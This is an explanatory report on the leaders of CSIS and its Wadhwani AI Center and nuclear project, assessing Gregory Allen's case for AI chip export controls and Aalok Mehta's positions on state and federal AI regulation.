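# The Leaders of CSIS and Its Wadhwani AI Center on AI Policy

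## Who leads CSIS and its AI and nuclear programs?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on defense, foreign policy, economic security, technology and global development. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it has been independent since 1987. It has more than 275 full-time staff. Congress, the executive branch and the news media regularly ask its scholars for explanations and recommendations. CSIS says its advice has sometimes become law, and it traces the Goldwater-Nichols legislation, which reformed the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to one of its panels in 1985.

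The CSIS programs that deal most directly with AI and nuclear weapons are the Wadhwani AI Center, which studies AI policy for the United States and its allies, and the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI), which trains and brings together specialists in nuclear policy. Their directors and CSIS's chief executives have spoken or written about subjects that involve export controls, frontier AI and NC3. Export controls are government rules that ban, or require a license for, the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The most relevant ones here cover AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models in data centers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which a leader receives warning of an attack and can order the use of nuclear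 weapons.

The three people now in charge were all still in their posts when CSIS last listed them, in the autumn of 2026.

| Post | Holder | Since | Predecessor | Latest listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive officer | Joseph Dunford | May 7, 2026 | John Hamre (January 2000 to May 2026) | October 6, 2026 |
| Director, Wadhwani AI Center | Aalok Mehta | November 2025 | Gregory Allen (founding director, from April 2023) | November 1, 2026 |
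| Director, PONI | Heather Williams | May 2022 | Rebecca Hersman (April 2015 to April 2022) | November 22, 2026 |

### Titles and powers

Several jobs at CSIS carry the title "president." Hamre was president and chief executive officer. Dunford is only chief executive officer, although Satellogic, a satellite company whose board he sits on, still calls him president and chief executive officer. In May 2026 CSIS listed Craig Cohen as president and chief operating officer. In that job he is a deputy to the chief executive, and his duties include raising funds and recruiting program directors. Each research department also has its own president.

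When CSIS (2026) announced Dunford's appointment as chief executive, it said he would oversee all of its research programming and operations and guide its strategy and growth. Below him, department presidents each run a group of programs. As of December 5, 2026, Navin Girishankar is president of the Economic Security and Technology Department, which houses the AI center. According to CSIS, he leads a team of more than 50 experts and was previously counselor to the deputy secretary of commerce, when he helped shape the investment framework behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. Chris Fall became a vice president under him in October 2026 (CSIS, 2026). PONI is part of the Defense and Security Department, whose president, Seth Jones, leads more than 150 resident and non-resident staff, according to CSIS.

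CSIS's vacancy notice *Director, Chinese Technology and Economics / Trustee Chair* advertises a program director's post alongside Mehta's, in one of the seven programs of Girishankar's department. The director reports to the department president, sets the research agenda, recruits the team and cultivates officials in Congress and the administration. The director must also raise money by writing research proposals and courting companies, investors and foundations. Mehta's terms may differ in detail, but the advertised job combines considerable freedom over what to study with a constant need to fund it. The chief executive, two levels above the director, can shape the work through appointments, budgets and priorities, but has little reason to decide what a given paper on AI concludes.

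### From Hamre to Dunford

Hamre ran CSIS for 26 years. He had trained in international politics and economics, and he spent six years at the Congressional Budget Office, then ten on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he was mainly responsible for procurement, research and development programs. At the Pentagon he was comptroller, the official who prepares and presents the defense budget. For part of his time leading CSIS, which studies defense policy, he also advised the officials who made that policy. According to CSIS, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made him chairman of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers, in 2007, and he served four secretaries in that role.

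Hamre announced in 2025 that he would retire. CSIS named Dunford as his successor on March 12, 2026, and Dunford took over on May 7. Hamre remains affiliated with CSIS, which lists him as CEO emeritus and holder of its Langone Chair in American Leadership.

Dunford is a retired Marine general who rose through the infantry. He commanded a regiment in the invasion of Iraq, led the international force in Afghanistan from February 2013 to August 2014, and became commandant of the Marine Corps. From October 2015 to September 2019 he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the American military and the president's principal military adviser, under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. That experience bears directly on military AI and nuclear command, but is less of a guide to his views on regulating AI companies. None of the events that CSIS lists for him since he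 took office has AI in its title; they concern African policy, the role of the chairman, American statecraft, and economic and energy security with Japan.

### The Wadhwani AI Center

Gregory Allen joined CSIS from the Defense Department in 2022 and ran its AI governance project. On April 3, 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general political interest, CSIS (2023) launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now called the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director. Romesh Wadhwani, the founding donor, committed $5 million. He was a CSIS trustee and a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded and led software and AI companies, so he had ties to both the institution that received the gift and the industry the center would study.

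Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for bringing AI into the armed forces. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography *Gregory C. Allen*, he oversaw the Defense Department's AI strategy, developed mechanisms for AI governance and ethics, and led talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Before that, he was head of market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin. His later reports on chips draw on his experience analyzing both what armed forces want from AI and how a high-technology firm assesses its rivals.

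Mehta's appointment followed on November 4, 2025. He had worked in civilian government and at AI companies. He managed technology policy at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and at the National Economic Council, and advised the Federal Communications Commission. He also worked on the House of Representatives' appropriations staff, where CSIS says he covered the technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators. He then led U.S. policy at OpenAI during the launches of the image generator DALL-E 2 and of ChatGPT, advised the nonprofit SeedAI, and became responsible AI policy lead at Google, covering testing, evaluation and legislation. His doctoral dissertation was on AI competition between the United States and China. Few people who comment on AI legislation have worked both on regulators' budgets and at two of the companies it would bind. Readers could reasonably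 treat his company experience as both a source of expertise and a reason for caution when he discusses state AI laws.

The center's stated purpose widened when its director changed. In 2023, CSIS described the center's task as helping officials understand fast-moving technologies and their effects on national security. The brief that CSIS (2025) set out for Mehta still includes national security, but it starts with competition "across the full AI stack", from data centers to frontier models and applications. It also covers the economic effects of AI, support for workers who must change jobs, and responsible governance.

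Allen stayed on for a time as a senior adviser, then left in April 2026. He announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, where he also introduced Mehta as the new host of the show he had founded. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker's biography for a semiconductor trade fair, lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, which it describes as an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. He also hosts The AI Power Podcast and writes a newsletter called Decision Tree. His publications there since April 2026 are not CSIS work, though his earlier reports remain on the CSIS record under his name.

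### The Project on Nuclear Issues

PONI began in 2003 and is as much a training program as a research group. It runs the Nuclear Scholars Initiative and a conference series for younger specialists, and it publishes their papers. Its most recent fall conference took place on November 17, 2026. Much of PONI's effect on policy therefore probably comes through the later careers of its alumni, which is harder to trace than the effect of a published recommendation. Through PONI, CSIS also worked with partner institutes in London and Paris to organize private dialogues in which senior British, French and American experts looked for common ground on deterrence, arms control and nonproliferation. By February 2019, these dialogues had been running for ten years.

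Heather Williams is one of those alumni in a loose sense. When she became director on May 16, 2022, she said that the PONI community had been important to her career, and CSIS (2022) quoted her describing its purpose as "supporting early- and mid-career experts and generating new ideas and practical policy solutions." She had been a senior lecturer at King's College London and a fellow at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and had advised a House of Lords inquiry into nuclear disarmament. She had also written an article in *The Washington Quarterly* on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability, an unusual argument in a field that more often treats AI as a danger. According to CSIS's *Heather Williams*, she sits on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Affairs and has been a member of the Defense Science Board and of the State Department's International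 Security Advisory Board.

Her predecessor, Rebecca Hersman, came to PONI from the Pentagon in April 2015. She had been deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering weapons of mass destruction, according to National Defense University's *Rebecca Hersman*. She returned to government in April 2022 as director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against such weapons (DTRA 2022). She left the agency in January 2025 and, according to GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman*, is now a senior research scholar at that AI governance institute, where she works on emerging technologies and nuclear risk. Both she and her successor at PONI have taken up AI as part of their subject.

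### Whose views a CSIS report carries

CSIS (2006) states in a standing notice on its publications that it "does not take specific policy positions" and that all views and conclusions are the author's alone. A sentence or headline such as "CSIS supports tighter export controls" is therefore wrong. Allen supported them, in reports that can be cited by date. Mehta succeeded Allen as director, but that does not mean he shares Allen's conclusions, and Dunford does not endorse a paper by allowing its publication. CSIS lists some collective works under the byline "CSIS Scholars", including a September 2026 commentary on the White House summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. A reader who wants to cite a view from one of these has to find out who wrote that part.

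The rule covers conclusions, but the leadership still influences which questions scholars study. The announcement of Mehta's appointment framed the center's work around the future of American leadership in AI, and Girishankar called AI "the backbone of American economic and national power." A scholar who accepts that frame can argue for or against almost any particular measure. No rule would prevent a scholar from questioning whether American leadership is the right goal, but that scholar would fit awkwardly into the program's brief.

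### Donors and outside posts

Individuals, foundations, companies and governments fund CSIS's work. CSIS promises in its *Financial Information* to publish its donors every year and to disclose support for a specific project on the publication or event it paid for. The current list, *Our Donors*, covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. Some of the money is for particular projects, some is unrestricted, and some goes to the endowment.

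CSIS groups its donors by how much they gave, but the lists are undated and may be out of date. Several of the corporate donors have a direct stake in AI policy. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm in the top band, $250,000 and up, along with the arms makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX. Google, Microsoft and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gave $100,000 to $249,999. NVIDIA, Meta and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave $50,000 to $99,999. The top band of CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* consists of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the last three are central to the chip trade that export controls disrupt. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists the Wadhwani Foundation in the top band. It also lists two donors known for funding work on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund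 at $100,000 to $249,999 and Open Philanthropy in the lowest band.

These bands do not show how much CSIS depends on any one donor, since the highest has no ceiling, and they do not link gifts to programs. Donors' interests also differ. Allen argued for restricting chip sales while working at CSIS, which has taken money from NVIDIA and ASML, two companies that lose business under such restrictions. The project-level disclosure on each report is a better place to look for a conflict of interest.

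Dunford, the chief executive, also holds outside posts. He is a partner at Liberty Strategic Capital, former Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's private equity firm, which invests in technology and cybersecurity companies. In February 2022 he joined the board of Satellogic, which sells high-resolution satellite imagery (SatNews, 2022). Satellogic still listed him as a director after June 2026, with his CSIS job in his biography. CSIS's biography of him includes Liberty and a seat on the board of Bessemer Trust, a wealth manager, but omits Satellogic. One larger overlap has ended. Lockheed Martin, a major weapons contractor and one of CSIS's biggest corporate donors, told shareholders in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that Dunford would not stand for reelection after six years on its board.

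## What is Gregory Allen's case for chip export controls, and does it hold up?

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them. Allen, who then ran CSIS's AI governance project, backed the new rules that month in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Over the next three years, he defended the policy and criticized how Washington carried it out.

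Allen argues that China will try to stop relying on American chips whatever Washington does, so selling it chips won't make it dependent for long. He also argues that broad, well-enforced controls can keep China's AI industry short of computing power for years. The evidence for the first claim is good. The second has held so far, though less firmly than Allen expected, and some of his CSIS colleagues think the controls are helping China to escape them.

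### Four blocked paths

Allen began with an objection he considered sound. After news broke in September 2022 that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China, critics said this would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. One brokerage estimated that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. This was partly because customers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, have to solve hard programming problems themselves. Without Nvidia, Chinese buyers would have a strong reason to do that work for a domestic chip.

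Allen read the October rules as a series of blocks, each closing a way around the one before. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own, so the rules restricted chip design software, which three largely US-based firms dominate. Software is easy to pirate, so the rules also stopped factories anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. They cut off factories inside China from advanced American equipment and from the engineers who install and repair it. China could respond by building its own equipment, so the rules also covered the components for it. Removing any one of the four blocks would make the others much less effective.

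Allen also explained why the ban had to cover civilian buyers. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centers, but the centers got them through shell companies. He described the Biden administration's aim in the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill," but he also called the policy "an astutely targeted step forward" and asked for more.

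### What the rule says

Allen wrote that the ban covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of the rule, confirms the connection speed, but the figure of 300 trillion is correct only for 16-bit arithmetic. The rule multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and it covers chips that score 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800) or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible, gave the number as "300 TOPS at 16 bits" in her *Written Presentation* (2022). Allen left out the bit length, but this hardly affects his argument.

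The connection speed threshold turned out to matter more. The US government wanted to restrict chips that work together in large data centers, but not those in game consoles. The controls applied only to chips that met the thresholds for both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could keep the processing power, slow the connections and continue selling to China. It sold the H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, until the Commerce Department rewrote the threshold in October 2023.

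The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The October rule applied this test to advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China. It also widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign buyers whose purchases require special licenses. Since every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, a Taiwanese factory that makes a banned chip for a Chinese designer breaks American law and risks losing its suppliers.

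Allen also listed gaps in the controls. Chinese cloud companies could buy more chips than they needed for data centers abroad and smuggle the surplus home. The AI chip designer Cambricon was not yet on the Entity List. Allies had not joined the controls, a problem he revisited in a 2025 study of their legal authority to impose them. Congress had given the bureau little new money for enforcement, although the bureau expected the chip controls alone to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

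### What happened to the equipment trade

By 2024 critics were arguing that the controls hurt American firms and helped Chinese ones. Allen answered them in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), using company accounts and trade statistics on chipmaking equipment. The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the U.S. government, funded the study.

In 2023 Chinese suppliers provided only 3.2 percent of the world's equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought, nearly all of it for older kinds of chip. Foreign suppliers kept growing in China, and the three largest American firms' revenue grew faster there than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen thought Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines before the next round of restrictions, so he did not take this growth as proof that the controls were painless.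 The chief executives of two European suppliers said in July 2024 that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. Allen inferred that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

Allen's most striking figure is the three American firms' equipment sales to China divided by the value of all such equipment exported to China from the United States. The ratio would be close to 1 if the firms shipped everything from home. It rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020, and from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, when only about a third of the equipment, by value, shipped from the United States. The ratio cannot prove that controls caused the shift, since companies have other reasons to build in Singapore or Malaysia. But KLA, one of the three firms, told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect its tools from California, and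 it also had plants in Israel and Singapore. Allen's claim that controls "likely caused" the shift seems fair.

Allen concluded that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Production moves abroad, foreign rivals take the sales and China invests in its own suppliers, while enough technology still reaches China to weaken the controls' effect. The ratio is evidence of one of these drawbacks but doesn't measure any of the benefits, and someone who accepts Allen's conclusion could argue for looser controls instead. He rules this out because he thinks China will not go back to depending on American suppliers, so the drawbacks would remain even if the controls were lifted.

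The study acknowledges that it leaves out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be investing heavily, and that its research spending figures for Naura, a leading Chinese supplier, include batteries and solar equipment. Chinese research spending grew more slowly after 2021. This is consistent with Allen's view that the drive for self-sufficiency was already near full speed before the 2022 controls, but he says the data are not enough to show whether he is right.

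### The argument he took to the Senate

On December 2, 2025, Allen presented his full case to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). To show the stakes, he said analysts expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, well above the $326 billion, in today's money, that the Apollo program cost over 13 years. He argued that AI runs on chips and that computing power is America's largest single advantage over China. As evidence, he cited Chinese executives, including Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the problem and money never had been. Liang's statement is better evidence than American claims about Chinese weakness, although a company that wants more chips has its own reasons to complain in public.

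Next he considered what would have happened without controls. Huawei launched a 7-nanometer AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia did. The nanometer figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers are more advanced. Taiwan's TSMC made the Huawei chip, and in 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC just as Beijing was ordering government agencies to drop foreign technology. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns, but controls blocked the sale. Allen said that if the machine had arrived, Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's best. The Huawei episode is the most persuasive part of the testimony, because the company had a competitive product and a guaranteed market and then lost its manufacturer.

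Critics reply that sales to China fund American research and weaken China's motive to build its own chip industry. Allen answered by citing solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no controls on solar manufacturing equipment, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla built up Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. These cases show that open trade does not keep China dependent, but Allen admits they do not show that controls would have stopped China from building these industries. They also leave open whether controls speed up a push for self-sufficiency that would have happened anyway.

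Allen accepted that controls had made China want independence more, but the effort had started earlier. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory chipmaker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain. China's desire to make advanced tools also did not mean it could make them. Allen told the senators that since no American policy would change China's goal, the aim should be to make reaching it "as expensive and complicated as possible."

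### Are chips like submarines?

Allen asked what China would do if it could freely buy American nuclear submarines. He answered that it would buy them, take them apart, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The extra revenue for American builders would not make up for what China learned. So, he argued, nobody should expect to preserve a lead in a strategic technology by selling it.

The comparison works well for chipmaking equipment, which was its subject when Allen first used it in 2024, because Chinese firms take Western machines apart to copy them. It works less well for AI chips, to which he extended it in the testimony. China's main difficulty is manufacturing chips at scale, and a finished chip reveals little about how to do that. Submarines also have no equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips become harder for Huawei to win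 over, as Allen himself explained in 2022, so selling chips can create some dependence that selling submarines would not.

Chips do resemble submarines in another way, because the buyer can use them immediately. Allen stressed this in August 2025, when Washington was debating sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted him as saying it was "crystal clear" that the best Chinese AI companies thought H20s would help them, an argument that does not depend on the submarine comparison.

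### The dispute inside CSIS

Three of Allen's CSIS colleagues assess the controls differently. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell (2026) argue that the controls have mainly sped up China's self-sufficiency. For decades Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, but they were reluctant because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave them their own reason to switch, because they might lose access to foreign chips. Chinese firms' share of the country's chipmaking equipment market also rose, from 10–15 percent before the controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30 percent.

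Both sides agree that China's goal is older than the controls and that the controls made it more urgent. They also agree that China has struggled to get past 7 nanometers and that its toolmakers sell mostly to factories making older chips.

Their numbers are harder to reconcile. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, uses yet another figure for 2024, little more than half the one Allen's colleagues give.

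| Period | Chinese suppliers' share of China's equipment market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% (15% in an estimate by Bernstein, an equity research firm) | Allen |
| 2024 | 13.6% | Foreign Policy In Focus |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

The gap between Allen's 9.6 percent and his colleagues' 35 percent is not a valid measure of growth. Stockpiling distorts the trend as well. If Chinese factories buy $10 billion of domestic tools and $90 billion of foreign ones while they stockpile, then $10 billion and $40 billion once their warehouses are full, the domestic share doubles to 20 percent even though Chinese toolmakers have sold nothing extra. But stockpiling is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Shivakumar and colleagues cite a 2025 CSIS study in which many American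 toolmakers reported that their sales to China were still rising, but by much less than if Chinese customers had not been designing out American equipment.

A comparison between kinds of equipment would separate the two accounts. If controls cause the switch, Chinese suppliers should gain fastest in the tools that Washington restricts and among the factories it has blacklisted. On Allen's account, they should instead gain fastest where the technology is easiest, regardless of the controls. He cites a Bernstein analysis of progress across the chip industry that supports his view, but it dates from September 2024, before the jump his colleagues report. YMTC's campaign complicates both accounts because it suggests that fear of controls is enough to start the switch, in which case lifting the controls now would not undo it.

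Other CSIS scholars are divided. Girishankar and Borman defend the controls in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that the controls can delay China but wants narrower restrictions and more investment at home.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study from outside CSIS of Western allies' Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, challenges Allen's remedy. As those controls grew, enforcement weakened and allies had more reason to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Allen wants controls with fewer gaps, but every gap that Washington closes adds goods to inspect and allies to persuade. He recognized the enforcement problem in 2022 and proposed a larger budget and more help from the intelligence agencies, but the Cold War record suggests that this may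 not be enough.

### How his 2022 expectations fared

Allen expected the equipment controls to be "a devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips and especially hard to evade. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts that within a year Huawei was selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. Allen had warned about hoarding, but he underestimated what SMIC could do with the equipment it already had. The limit on how advanced China's chips can be has held up better, and in December 2025 he could still describe SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometers. Shivakumar and colleagues mention reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If that machine can produce chips in volume, China will have overcome the last of Allen's four blocks.

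Allen also expected Washington to keep the performance threshold fixed while the rest of the world advanced. Instead, on January 13, 2026, the Trump administration opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called six times better than the best chip available to China. A 25 percent tariff imposed the next day works as an export fee, according to the Center for New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). Exporters must also certify that they sell China less than half as many of each model as they have sold in the United States, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* from IAPS, an AI policy institute.

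Beijing then blocked imports of the H200, turning down a better chip to protect its own industry. Allen discussed the block that month in a podcast episode, *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. The block fits his view that no American policy would change China's goal, although in his submarine example China bought everything it could. It also fits his colleagues' view, since the controls may have made Beijing this determined.

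China's production of AI chips remains very small. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, citing estimates by the Institute for Progress, put the computing capacity of Huawei's 2026 output at about 1 to 2 percent of America's.

Chinese companies have far more computing power than Huawei's output would suggest, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, 2026) projects that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. Strict enforcement and an end to H200 licenses would raise the ratio to twelve. On this estimate, about half of China's computing power in 2027 will come from sources that Washington could cut off. Allen's warning about overseas data centers was among the most accurate parts of his 2022 report. The Commerce Department acted on part of the problem only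 in November 2026, with a rule against Chinese firms renting American chips abroad.

In the same projections, the value of strict controls depends on who is right in the dispute inside CSIS. With strict controls, the American lead in 2030 is seventeenfold if China's chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows fast. With looser controls, it is fivefold or threefold. If controls don't affect how fast China builds, strict ones produce the larger lead in either case. But if strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones would allow slow growth, the 2030 lead is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls will only have given the United States a larger lead for a few years before then. Allen's case is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive.

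### Mehta and the controls on Anthropic's models

Mehta wrote none of the CSIS work on export controls described above. He had an obvious occasion to give a view in June 2026, when the Trump administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. A directive of June 12 restricted access by non-US nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. In the CSIS commentary *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a trade columnist who retired from the think tank in March 2026 finds that controlling too much and controlling too little both fail, and would rather the United States "run faster."

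Allen's argument for chip controls does not easily apply to AI models. It depends on machines and components that took the American industry decades to develop and that few companies can supply. But a model is software that people can use from anywhere over a network, and anyone who steals a copy of the file has the whole product.

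## What have the AI center's directors said about regulating AI?

Gregory Allen's published advice on AI safety relies on voluntary testing and international cooperation, and he discussed legislation mostly as an interviewer and podcast host. Aalok Mehta has argued in print for a single federal AI law, but he opposes attacking state laws before Congress passes one. In a joint report, he also makes a case for binding duties on frontier developers.

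### Allen and the safety institutes

In November 2023 the United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research ways to make them safer. Other governments followed, and in May 2024 the United States launched a network of ten members to link them. Allen interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American institute, in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). In October 2024 he and Georgia Adamson, a research associate at the center, advised the network in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

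Allen and Adamson urged the member institutes to do a few projects well. They said the institutes should settle a research agenda and then agree on how to test models, so that a term like "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) means the same thing everywhere. They also recommended meeting about every six months, giving more say to members that contribute more money and expertise, and requiring new members to show that they can contribute. They wanted the United States to lead, but thought it should earn that role by providing funding.

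None of their nine recommendations would put a legal duty on an AI developer. They compared safety work to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they can stop. They also suggested that the institutes follow the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose five-star crash ratings carmakers use in advertising. But that agency also sets mandatory standards and can order recalls, so its record is not good evidence that voluntary testing is enough. Crash ratings also mainly protect the person buying the car. If an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be its customers, so the market rewards safety less.

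Microsoft funded the report and had signed a letter cited in it, which asked Congress to establish the American institute in law. The report's advice suited Microsoft, which preferred government testing to government orders, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

Allen and Adamson saw a practical benefit for the US government in sharing a network with the EU's AI Office. The EU AI Act left the details of its duties for frontier developers to a later code of practice, and nearly all of those developers were American. The network would let the US government influence rules that American companies would have to follow. Allen and Adamson also warned that if ten jurisdictions each measured safety differently, compliance could cost too much and hold back trade.

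Some of this advice has held up. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still tests models by agreement with the leading companies. Allen and Adamson had also hoped that the international AI summits would drop "doom and gloom" and present safety as a route to trust and adoption, but the summits went further and largely dropped safety as a theme.

### What Allen explained or hosted

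In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Allen discussed the law on his podcast in October, but the episode description on Podfriend, a podcast directory, doesn't show whether he supports or opposes it.

Allen also covered the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation." He discussed companies' submissions to the plan in *AI Action Plan RFI, California's AI Policy Working Group Report*. In July 2025 he interviewed Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about the finished document. A week later he covered the industry's response to Europe's code of practice, according to the episode list in PodcastAI's *The AI Policy Podcast* (2025). These records show what interested him, but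 not whether he wanted binding rules for AI developers, though he did want them for chip exports.

### Mehta's argument about state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband and other federal money from states with "onerous" ones, and asked Congress for a national law. Mehta, who had become director five weeks earlier, replied the next day in the CSIS commentary *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

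He conceded that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, and that the patchwork of state privacy laws already burdens small companies heavily. He called preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, "a worthwhile goal." But he objected that the order attacked state laws immediately and left their replacement to an indefinite future.

Mehta's argument starts with a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent put speed first. He expected that overriding state laws without a replacement would deepen distrust of AI and slow its adoption, just as China was pushing adoption hard. The poll supports the claim that people want rules, but it gives little evidence about whether they want states to make them. He has better evidence that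 overriding state laws this way lacked political support, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

He also denied that the matter was urgent. He saw little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development, and he thought many of them addressed real harms. He doubted promises of a federal law because Congress had worked on comprehensive privacy legislation for more than 20 years without finishing it. His reading of the evidence on state laws was fair in December 2025, but it came before SB 53 and New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, had time to slow anyone down. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

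Mehta also defended the states as places to try out policy, quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 remark that a state may serve as a "laboratory." He thought the order was needlessly hostile to state legislators and likely to face constitutional challenges. He argued that conflicting rules would hurt American companies abroad as well as at home, and that the United States could not credibly ask other countries for uniform rules without a national law of its own.

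The Brandeis quotation is the weakest part of his case. Brandeis was defending experiments "without risk to the rest of the country," but an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that rules for a general-purpose technology easily affect people in other states. A developer that retrains a model to satisfy California will probably sell the same model in Ohio, whose voters had no say in California's rules. R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* warns that California could write the rules for everyone. In Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, Frazier adds that the founders gave Congress its powers to deal with problems like threats to national security and economic stability. The Cato Institute welcomed the order for similar reasons.

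Mehta doesn't address the point about other states' residents in his commentary. He would have to reply that he accepts the goal but disputes the timing, and history supports him on the timing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress does not usually preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. But Carnegie also lists restraining outlier states among Congress's usual reasons for preemption, which supports his critics' concern.

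Mehta wanted the administration to delay the order and draft a law that Congress could pass along with preemption. The law could draw on what states had learned and on practices the industry already accepted, such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits.

### Binding duties for frontier developers

Mehta developed that alternative in 2026 with Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow at the center, in *Toward a Federal Framework*. They compared nine sets of rules, including six state bills, Europe's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them.

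The comparison gives Mehta a second reply to people who fear outlier states, which is that states propose strict rules but the political process removes most of them before they take effect. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, went further than the EU AI Act, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Later bills dropped that requirement and moved toward disclosure.

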